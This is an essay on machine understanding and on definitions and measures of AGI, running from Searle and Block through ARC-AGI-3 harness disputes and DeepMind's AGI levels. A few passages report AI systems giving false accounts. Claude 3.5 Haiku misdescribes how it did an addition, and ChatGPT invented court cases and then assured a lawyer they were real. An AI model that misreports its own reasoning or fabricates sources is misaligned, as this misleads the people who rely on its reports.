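Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. He was attacking "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He did not object to weak AI, which uses computers to simulate mental abilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* stresses that his argument does not apply to it.

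Premise 3 is the vulnerable one. According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of the machine, and understanding might belong to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports Searle's answer that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, even with the whole system inside him. Searle also found it ridiculous that a man who doesn't understand Chinese could understand it together with bits of paper.

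But a part can lack an ability that the whole has. The philosopher David Cole imagined that each of his neurons was conscious. None of them would understand English, and they might find it absurd that together they produced somebody who did. The example shows that the man's ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence about whether the room understands it, though it doesn't prove that the room does.

The size of present models also makes Searle's picture harder to trust. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, and producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight. At one operation a second, the man in Searle's room would need more than 25,000 years for each token. Intuitions about a man with a rule book may be of little use in judging a process on that scale. However, Searle's argument never depended on speed, and a defender can reply that performing meaningless operations faster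 does not give them meaning.

Understanding differs from consciousness, though Searle came to treat them together. Being conscious means having experiences, such as pain or the taste of coffee, while understanding a sentence roughly means grasping what it is about and what follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a program might understand language and feel nothing, and that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding a word. Turing admitted that consciousness was mysterious but didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question. Evidence that a model can reason about contract law is therefore not evidence that it feels anything, and doubts about its feelings are no reason to expect it to reason badly.

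### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine much simpler than Searle's. Programmers list every sensible conversation that somebody could type in an hour. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins exactly as the current one has, and prints the next line.

1. There are finitely many typed conversations of a given length, so such a list is possible in principle.
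2. A machine with the list would reply sensibly to anything.
3. It would have no intelligence of its own, because its programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list.

It follows that behaviour alone can't make something intelligent, and that how the machine arrives at its answers also matters. Turing himself touched on this idea when he mentioned a machine with a recording of somebody reading a sonnet and a switch to turn it on.

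Few people reject premise 3. The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. If each word of a conversation could sensibly continue in ten ways, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew this and said it was beside his point, since he was arguing about what the word "intelligence" means. But the reply is strong when judging machines that do exist. The 405 billion weights of the LLaMa model cannot hold a list of all sensible conversations, so a model that converses sensibly for 15 minutes must be computing many of its replies in a way that needs less storage.

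A model could still store common phrases and stock arguments, recombine them, and do well when the conversation stays close to its training text. Most current critics have something like this in mind.

### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is.

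1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside it, above all what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A system trained only to predict text meets the language and nothing outside it.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from examples that show only one side of it.

So a system trained in this way cannot learn meaning. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen takes a similar view. We assume that a person who says "It's raining" has felt rain on their skin, and she thinks genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way ChatGPT isn't.

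Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless answers. A current chatbot gives usable advice. This shows that the bear message was a bad test, but it doesn't refute their argument, because chatbots learn from internet text, which includes a lot of writing about bears, while the octopus had only the islanders' messages.

There are serious replies to each premise. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill answered the first in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), arguing that much of a word's meaning lies in how the concept behind it relates to other concepts. People blind from birth, for instance, know a good deal about colours, and learnt much of it from other people's talk. The second premise no longer describes the systems people use. Even the first ChatGPT was trained on human ratings, and later models also learn from images and from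 whether their code runs. Bender and Koller themselves allowed that text combined with other data might teach meaning. The third premise overlooks a connection between text and the world. People write about real places and events, so the patterns in their writing partly reflect how those places and events are arranged. Researchers can test whether a model is able to recover that arrangement from text.

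*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, gave the charge the name that made it famous. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. A stochastic parrot strings together bits of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper is about other things, such as the energy that training uses and the prejudices in text from the internet. It drew public attention because Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in a dispute over it, although Google maintained that she had resigned. Four days after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that he was a stochastic parrot and so were his readers.

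Rapaport calls stochastic parroting a red herring. We judge people's intelligence by what they say and do, without inspecting their neurons, and he thinks we should judge machines by their output too. That is a fair account of how people judge intelligence, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to rely on a machine, because a system that has worked out how things are arranged and one that recombines phrases may give the same answers today and different ones in an unfamiliar case. *Interrogating artificial agency*, a philosophical paper on whether AI systems count as agents, concludes that we have to look at both behaviour and architecture.

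### Board positions and street maps

A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which a system can use to predict and plan. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for one in a small language model that they trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model never saw a board or the rules. After training on some 20 million randomly generated games, it proposed an illegal move about once in 10,000 predictions. Memorizing games cannot explain this, because the model did almost as well when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data.

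They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the numbers inside the model. The probe was wrong for about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they applied it to an untrained model. A probe can find information that a model never uses, so they also changed the internal numbers until the probe read a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This is good evidence that predicting the next item in a sequence can produce a world model, and it answers the octopus argument's third premise for this game. However, Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, and a list of moves determines the whole position, whereas newspaper articles don't determine the state of the world.

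Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes on LLaMa-2, a general language model, to recover roughly where cities lie on the globe and when historical figures lived. The evidence that the model uses this information is weaker than in the Othello case.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked the stricter question of whether good prediction implies a coherent world model. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan. A model with a coherent map should allow the same ways onward after two routes that end at the same junction, and should distinguish routes that end at different junctions. The models gave valid directions about 99% of the time but did badly on both checks. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the answers, it contained nonexistent roads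 and leaps across Central Park. "When I turn right, I am given one map of Manhattan," Vafa told the Harvard Gazette, and a left turn gave him a completely different one. The incoherence also caused errors on detours. When the researchers replaced about one turn in a hundred with a different legal turn, as a closed street might require, the share of valid routes fell to around two thirds in the model trained on shortest routes.

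In a later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied no law resembling Newton's.

Differences in training data explain much of the apparent conflict between the Othello and Manhattan results. A Manhattan model trained on random wanderings handled detours far better than one trained on efficient routes, and Vafa and colleagues found a more coherent board in an Othello model trained on random games than in one trained on championship games. A model trained only on sensible behaviour has few examples of unusual situations to learn from. These models were all small and trained from scratch on one narrow task, so neither experiment shows how coherent a large commercial model's picture of the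 world is. Vafa himself gives an example that favours understanding. A large language model asked how to stack a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and some grass gets the order right, though the question was presumably not in its training data.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 discs need 127 moves and 10 discs need 1,023.

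On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but both kinds failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, though they had room for longer ones. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. Sceptics took these results as proof that the models only appeared to reason.

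Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which began as a joke and named the AI model Claude Opus as co-author. It made three points about the test design. Long solutions exceeded the permitted answer length. Some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, had no solution, but the Apple team had marked the models wrong for not finding one. Models that failed to list every move for 15 discs could write a short program to generate them.

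The second point is decisive for the river puzzle, but the first explains less than it seems to. At around ten tokens a move, a Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs needs over 300,000 tokens, far above the limit of 64,000. But models were already failing at around 8 discs, which need only about 2,500. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Once they removed the impossible cases, models solved river crossings with more than a hundred pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around 8 discs, even when they could work in stages.

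The Apple team measured whether a model could write out a long series of steps without a mistake. Most people would fail at 255 moves with no pegs in front of them, and nobody would infer that they can't reason. The program isn't conclusive evidence that models can reason either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise and a model may remember the solution. The models tested were also those of early 2025, so the exact point at which they failed is weak evidence about systems released since.

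### Looking inside a commercial model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network do. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), Gurnee, now at Anthropic, and colleagues studied a modest skill. If a text has line breaks at a fixed width, Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue it and break the lines in the right places. To do this, it has to determine the line width, the number of characters already in the current line, and whether the next word will fit. It receives tokens rather than characters, so its input doesn't give these lengths directly.

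Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the character count as a position along a curve in its internal space. Some of its components calculate the distance left to the margin by rotating this curve relative to the curve for the line width. When the researchers changed these internal values, the model broke the line in a different place. They also designed strings of characters that disrupted the count, much as an optical illusion misleads the eye.

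Predicting a line break is word prediction, since a line break is just another token, but the model does this by comparing two lengths. The phrase "just predicting the next word" describes the task but not how the model does it. However, the study covers only one small skill in one model, and counting characters falls far short of understanding what the text is about.

Another Anthropic study bears on Turing's idea of an oral examination. Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and together they give the correct answer, 95. When asked how it had done this, the model falsely described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. People also give wrong accounts of how they reached an answer, but the finding means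 that an examiner should test more of the model's answers and give little weight to its account of how it reached them.

### Does the model know the law?

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers take before they can practise, with a score around the top 10% of candidates. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, argued that this ranking was too high. Although GPT-4 still passed, he estimated that it ranked at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays among people who passed.

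In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) uses the bar exam to argue against a comment in *Nature* that declared AGI had been reached. He would say that a model that passes the exam behaves as if it knew the law, and that those who say it does know the law assume an inner state nobody has observed.

Suppose the model is asked whether Ann and Bob have a contract. Ann posted a letter accepting Bob's offer on Monday, and on Tuesday she received his letter withdrawing the offer. The model correctly answers that they do, and explains that under the traditional rule an acceptance by post takes effect when it is posted, while a withdrawal takes effect only when it arrives.

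Turing would ask further questions, such as whether there is a contract if Bob's offer said that the acceptance must reach him by Friday and Ann's letter got lost. There is not, because Bob may set his own terms. If the model handled changes like this for as long as an examiner kept making them, Turing would see no more reason to deny that it knows the law than to deny that a law student does. Searle would not be persuaded by any number of correct answers, since the man in the room could give them too. Block would want to know how the model produced them, and would be right to worry that the original question is in many revision guides, from which the model could have learned the answer.

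On Bender and Koller's view, the model has learnt how lawyers' sentences follow one another but has had no contact with actual promises or letters. Their argument is weaker here than in the bear example, because so much of the law consists of texts about other texts. Vafa's two checks also apply here. The examiner can replace the bookshop in the story with a bakery, which should not affect the answer, and then change one date so that the correct answer is reversed. A model that passed the exam but failed these checks would be like the one that gave good directions from an impossible map.

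Salvaggio makes an exception for programming, because code either runs or fails, so a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He also says that judging language models by their behaviour is circular, because they are built to deceive anyone who judges that way. Jones and Bergen's results count against this, since GPT-4.5 usually failed to pass for human until somebody told it what kind of person to imitate. Circularity is a problem when developers train a model on material that resembles the test, but testers can address this by writing new questions.

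His strongest complaint is that current models do not even behave as if they know the law in ways that matter in practice, such as valuing truth. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it assured him it was. That was an early model, and later ones may do better. But this complaint is about behaviour, which is what a client has to go by when choosing a lawyer, human or AI. More testing can therefore settle it, though no test could settle whether knowing the law involves something that Turing's examiner could never detect.

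## Intelligence as a measurable quantity

The bar exam tests knowledge of the law, and Turing's game tests conversation. Neither gives a single scale for comparing a lawyer, a chess computer and a language model. Two well-known definitions are meant to provide one, the first based on what a system can do and the second on how little practice it needed to learn to do it.

### Success in every environment

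Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", worked out the older definition with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reduced a long list of experts' definitions to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then defined that ability mathematically.

An agent, in their sense, is anything that acts on an environment and gets back observations and rewards, including a person pressing buttons. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent eventually learns this and changes its guess.

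The score adds up the agent's success in all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

The intelligence of an agent π is the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) times V.

- Υ (upsilon) is the score, and π (pi) is the agent.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each μ (mu) is one of them.
- V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
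- K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter think an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen, a principle known as Occam's razor. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but examiners mark 58 as wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. One odd consequence of the weighting is that success in a hospital adds next to nothing to the score, because a program that describes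 a hospital is far longer than one that describes noughts and crosses.

The formula sensibly gives low scores to specialized systems. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would earn a very high reward at chess and little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter show that it would score lower than a crude program that only records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, because that program learns something in almost every environment.

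Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can calculate K in general. To know that a program is the shortest, one has to rule out every shorter one. Some of those never stop running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. The choice of programming language can also change K by a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small for any reasonable language, but even ten bits would change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. They suggest testing agents on a large sample of environments, with a substitute for K that counts a program's running time as well as its length.

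### How much practice a skill took

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can raise a program's skill by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. A program that stores a good response for enough situations could master any video game and still be useless at everything else. Such a program resembles Block's conversation machine, which looks up its replies, though Chollet was criticising how real laboratories measured progress.

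He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into skill at new tasks. His full formula is long, but for each task it comes roughly to this:

(skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the test departs from the practice. If the simplest program that performs perfectly on the practice also passes the test, the difficulty is 0 and the task adds nothing to the score. Chollet averages the results over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to the tasks people value.

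Suppose programs A and B learn an unfamiliar card game, and each then wins 80 of 100 test games. A practised for 20 games and B for 20 million. Assume both have a skill of 0.8, a generalisation difficulty of 0.5 and priors of 0.1. Experience is measured in useful information rather than games, so assume it is 0.1 for A and 0.7 for B. A then scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 2, and B scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. On Chollet's measure, A is four times as intelligent as B at this game. Legg and Hutter's measure, applied to the two finished programs, would count their success equally. It also rewards quick learning, but only learning that happens after the test begins.

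Which measure is better depends on what one wants to know. A patient choosing a surgeon cares about the surgeon's skill, not how many operations it took to acquire. Chollet's measure is more useful for judging how a machine will cope with a situation nobody prepared it for. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. Chollet did not claim that his definition was the only correct one.

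He also rejected the idea of a universal scale. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map and bad at finding the longest one, although a mathematician could regard the two problems as equally natural. He argued that human intelligence is general only over the problems people tend to meet, so a test's designer has to specify which tasks it covers. His own formula also relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. He therefore designed a set of puzzles to stand in for it.

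### Puzzles and games without instructions

The puzzles, known as ARC (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), use grids of coloured squares. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after, and must then draw the exact "after" grid for a new "before" grid. Each puzzle has a different, unstated rule. In one, a diagonal line grows across the grid until it hits a red obstacle and rebounds. Solvers need only the sort of knowledge about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that Chollet considers more or less innate.

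The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, published a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it that May. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 95.0% for the company's new model.

The foundation replaced puzzles with games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can press a few keys or select a square, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The game tu93, for instance, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover how to move, how fighting works and where the patrols will go. To score a model on each level, the test divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. If the human needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%.

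The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

| Test | Date | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | – | 3.0% |
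| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own table | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Short prompt, no tools; revised score | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

### What counts as the system

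A harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model can see, remember and do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and, after each move, keeps only the notes the model has written. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and compresses the record when it grows too long.

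OpenAI had complained about this in July. When it kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and compressed old moves instead of cutting them off, as it does in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and the public games are easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize later found the same effect on hidden games. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, far above its best result in the Standard harness.

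ARC Prize was cautious because identical conditions allow fair comparisons between companies, and because a harness can include its designers' understanding of the games. One built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0.0% on another. The second concern barely applies to the adapter, which provides memory but no advice about how to play, but the first still does. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the figures came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

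The dispute is about what counts as "the system". The better figure is 62.7% if the system is the model alone, and 99.9% if it includes the model's memory. TNW concludes that an assembled system earned the higher score, while OpenAI sells a model. But any developer can switch these features on, so OpenAI sells the assembled system too. Chollet's definition also supports counting the memory, because his formal description of an intelligent system includes an internal state and a rule for updating it after each experience. It is not obvious that an AI without its memory should be compared with a person who has one.

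Neither figure shows how much practice Astra had. The score counts actions from the first move of a game and ignores what the model saw in training. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on the older puzzles, the model used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, though nobody had mentioned ARC or the numbering. This suggests that it had seen ARC material in training. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them. The hidden games deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but not impossible. Astra's score is therefore strong evidence of skill at unfamiliar games, but weaker evidence of the efficiency that Chollet wanted to measure.

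There is also doubt about how much such games reveal. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, cleared every level of the rewritten games. Some of the early failures may therefore have come from trouble with the visual format, though the rewriting also removed some of the spatial puzzles. ARC Prize concedes that its games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

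### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun shares Chollet's view that intelligence shows in how one handles problems one has not trained for, as he told Gamble in *AI for the Real World*. He looks for it in the physical world. In a talk at Brown University, he explained that an intelligent system needs a world model in which it can try out actions before taking one (Brown University, 2026). It also has to plan at several levels, just as someone planning a trip to Paris decides how to travel long before deciding which muscles to move.

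LeCun said in May 2025 that making language models bigger would not produce human-level AI, as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records. In September 2026 he said again that language models were not a viable path to it, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*.

LeCun points to a gap between language and action. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports his comparison: teenagers learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself in all places. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but only in areas their operators have chosen. The comparison is less damaging to AI than it sounds, because the teenager already has some sixteen years of experience of moving objects, which Chollet's formula also counts. LeCun would presumably reply that this is his point, since the teenager already has a world model.

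Another reason is that a language model can give a probability to every possible next token, because the list of tokens is limited, but nobody can do the same for every pixel in the next frame of a video. When a glass falls off a table, a child can predict that it will break but not where each splinter will land. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts a video into a more abstract description and predicts only that, leaving out details such as the position of each splinter. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports his claim that models of this kind can already flag physically impossible events.

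He also compares how much data language models and children receive. According to Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a large language model might train on 20 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes have sent the brain around 115 terabytes in that time, at two megabytes a second. This shows that text is not the only plentiful source of data, but it doesn't show that intelligence needs visual data. Much of that data is repetitive, because successive moments of vision are mostly alike, and children born blind grow up intelligent without it.

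LeCun's alternative also has difficulties. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) finds that present world models predict and plan well over short periods but poorly over long ones. In an article by 蒋 (2026), *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that "world model" has come to mean whatever present AI lacks. Like everyone selling language models, LeCun has money at stake, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build the alternative.

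### The reply from mathematics and software

Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* reports LeCun's boldest claim, from a 2025 interview, that a language model has an enormous memory but does not invent new solutions. Results in mathematics now count heavily against this claim. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks. The conjecture is that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. A model cannot retrieve a solution from memory if nobody has solved the problem before. It may have combined known methods, but most mathematicians do that too. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

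Astra's use of software supports a similar reply, and bears more directly on planning. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote programs for tu93 that found routes, worked out fights and predicted the patrols, and another that checked its predictions against what happened. Together, these programs form a world model used for planning, in a system built around a language model. The test does not show that the same method would work in a kitchen, where much of what happens is unpredictable. By October 2026 LeCun granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, because those involve predictable sequences. That position is more defensible than the one about memory, and it leaves the physical world as the main point in dispute.

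### Uneven ability and its price

Success in mathematics does not necessarily carry over to other work. Many researchers describe AI's abilities as "jagged", meaning that a model may do one hard task very well and fail at another that looks easier. TNW cites tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Astra only matched two rivals at programming, and scored the same as its predecessor on a general index but worse on banking support and reasoning over long texts.

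*ARC-AGI-3* attributes this unevenness to training against automatic checks, which works only in fields that the model already knows broadly. It adds that human reasoning is not limited by knowledge of a field in this way. That is too generous to people, given how bad they are at finding the longest route. Unevenness is a particular problem for anyone who wants one number for intelligence. A single score works tolerably for people because those who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, but the same need not be true of machines. Legg and Hutter themselves warned that a collection of programs written for common IQ questions might earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless outside the test.

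A separate objection is that scores leave out price. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they finished, and it estimates that the equivalent electricity for the brainpower would cost less than a tenth of a cent. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Newer models are not always cheaper. Artificial Analysis found that Astra at full effort cost 75% more per task than the model it replaced.

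Neither formula includes money, though Chollet mentioned that computing power and energy could be added. Astra solved the games even if the price was high, but an employer choosing between a model and a worker has to consider the price.

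## What makes an AI general

On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". ARC Prize did not claim this, although Astra had solved nearly all of its games. Huang and his critics agreed on Astra's scores but disagreed about how many things a system has to do, and how well, before it counts as general.

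### Most of the work people are paid for

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), reviews nine definitions and finds two advantages in OpenAI's. It concerns what a system can do rather than how it works inside, and economic value can be measured. The paper's main criticism is that some things we associate with intelligence, such as emotional sensitivity, may have no clear price.

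The word "most" is also hard to apply. An AI that outdoes people at every job done on a computer but can do no other job would satisfy the charter only if computer jobs make up more than half of all valuable work, which may depend on whether one adds up wages or hours. If manual work doesn't count, the same AI would easily qualify. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI never meant to include manual work, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

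Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's public definition as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. Unlike the definition in OpenAI's charter, this version leaves out manual work and doesn't require the system to be autonomous or to outperform people, so an AI could meet it years earlier.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues, who include Shane Legg, replaced the single threshold for general AI with a grid. One axis is performance, measured against people. The other is generality, which is either narrow (a clearly defined task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills).

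| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Level with an unskilled person or slightly better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
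| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with adults who are literate and fluent in it. To qualify for a general level, a system must reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks, though it may be much better at some. It doesn't have to be in use. A system that could do an accountant's work counts even if the law forbids using it for that.

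Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most earlier definitions meant. They place the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at "Exceptional", so on their scale OpenAI set itself a harder target than most researchers had in mind.

The grid can't classify a new model until someone decides which tasks count, and Morris and colleagues left that to a future benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the levels, found that existing tests still missed parts of human cognition and had no robust comparison with people, and it proposed a fuller list of abilities. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a different objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, that the levels grade performance finely but treat generality as all or nothing. The two proposed grading generality as well, in five degrees.

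### A well-educated adult

Psychologists have measured general intelligence in people for over a century, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about it largely without consulting them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It counts a system as AGI if it can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by how scores on many tests vary together. Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

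| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's worst result was a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. This is tested with tasks that are easy for people, such as recalling the topic of yesterday's conversation or the ending of a draft novel read the day before. GPT-5 also got none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts, which is part of memory retrieval.

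Developers work around the missing memory by giving a model a search engine or a very long text to read at the start of each task. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. They are right about the practical limits, because rereading everything is expensive and fails on jobs that take weeks. But people also keep diaries and look things up. If a model with an external memory could do a job for a year, it would be odd to deny it the points because its memory was stored outside the model. Whoever scores Astra will have to decide whether to grade the model or the system built around it, a question that also came up over its harness.

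*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the ten scores, because an average lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Multiplying GPT-5's scores instead of adding them would give zero. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede the point. They note that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

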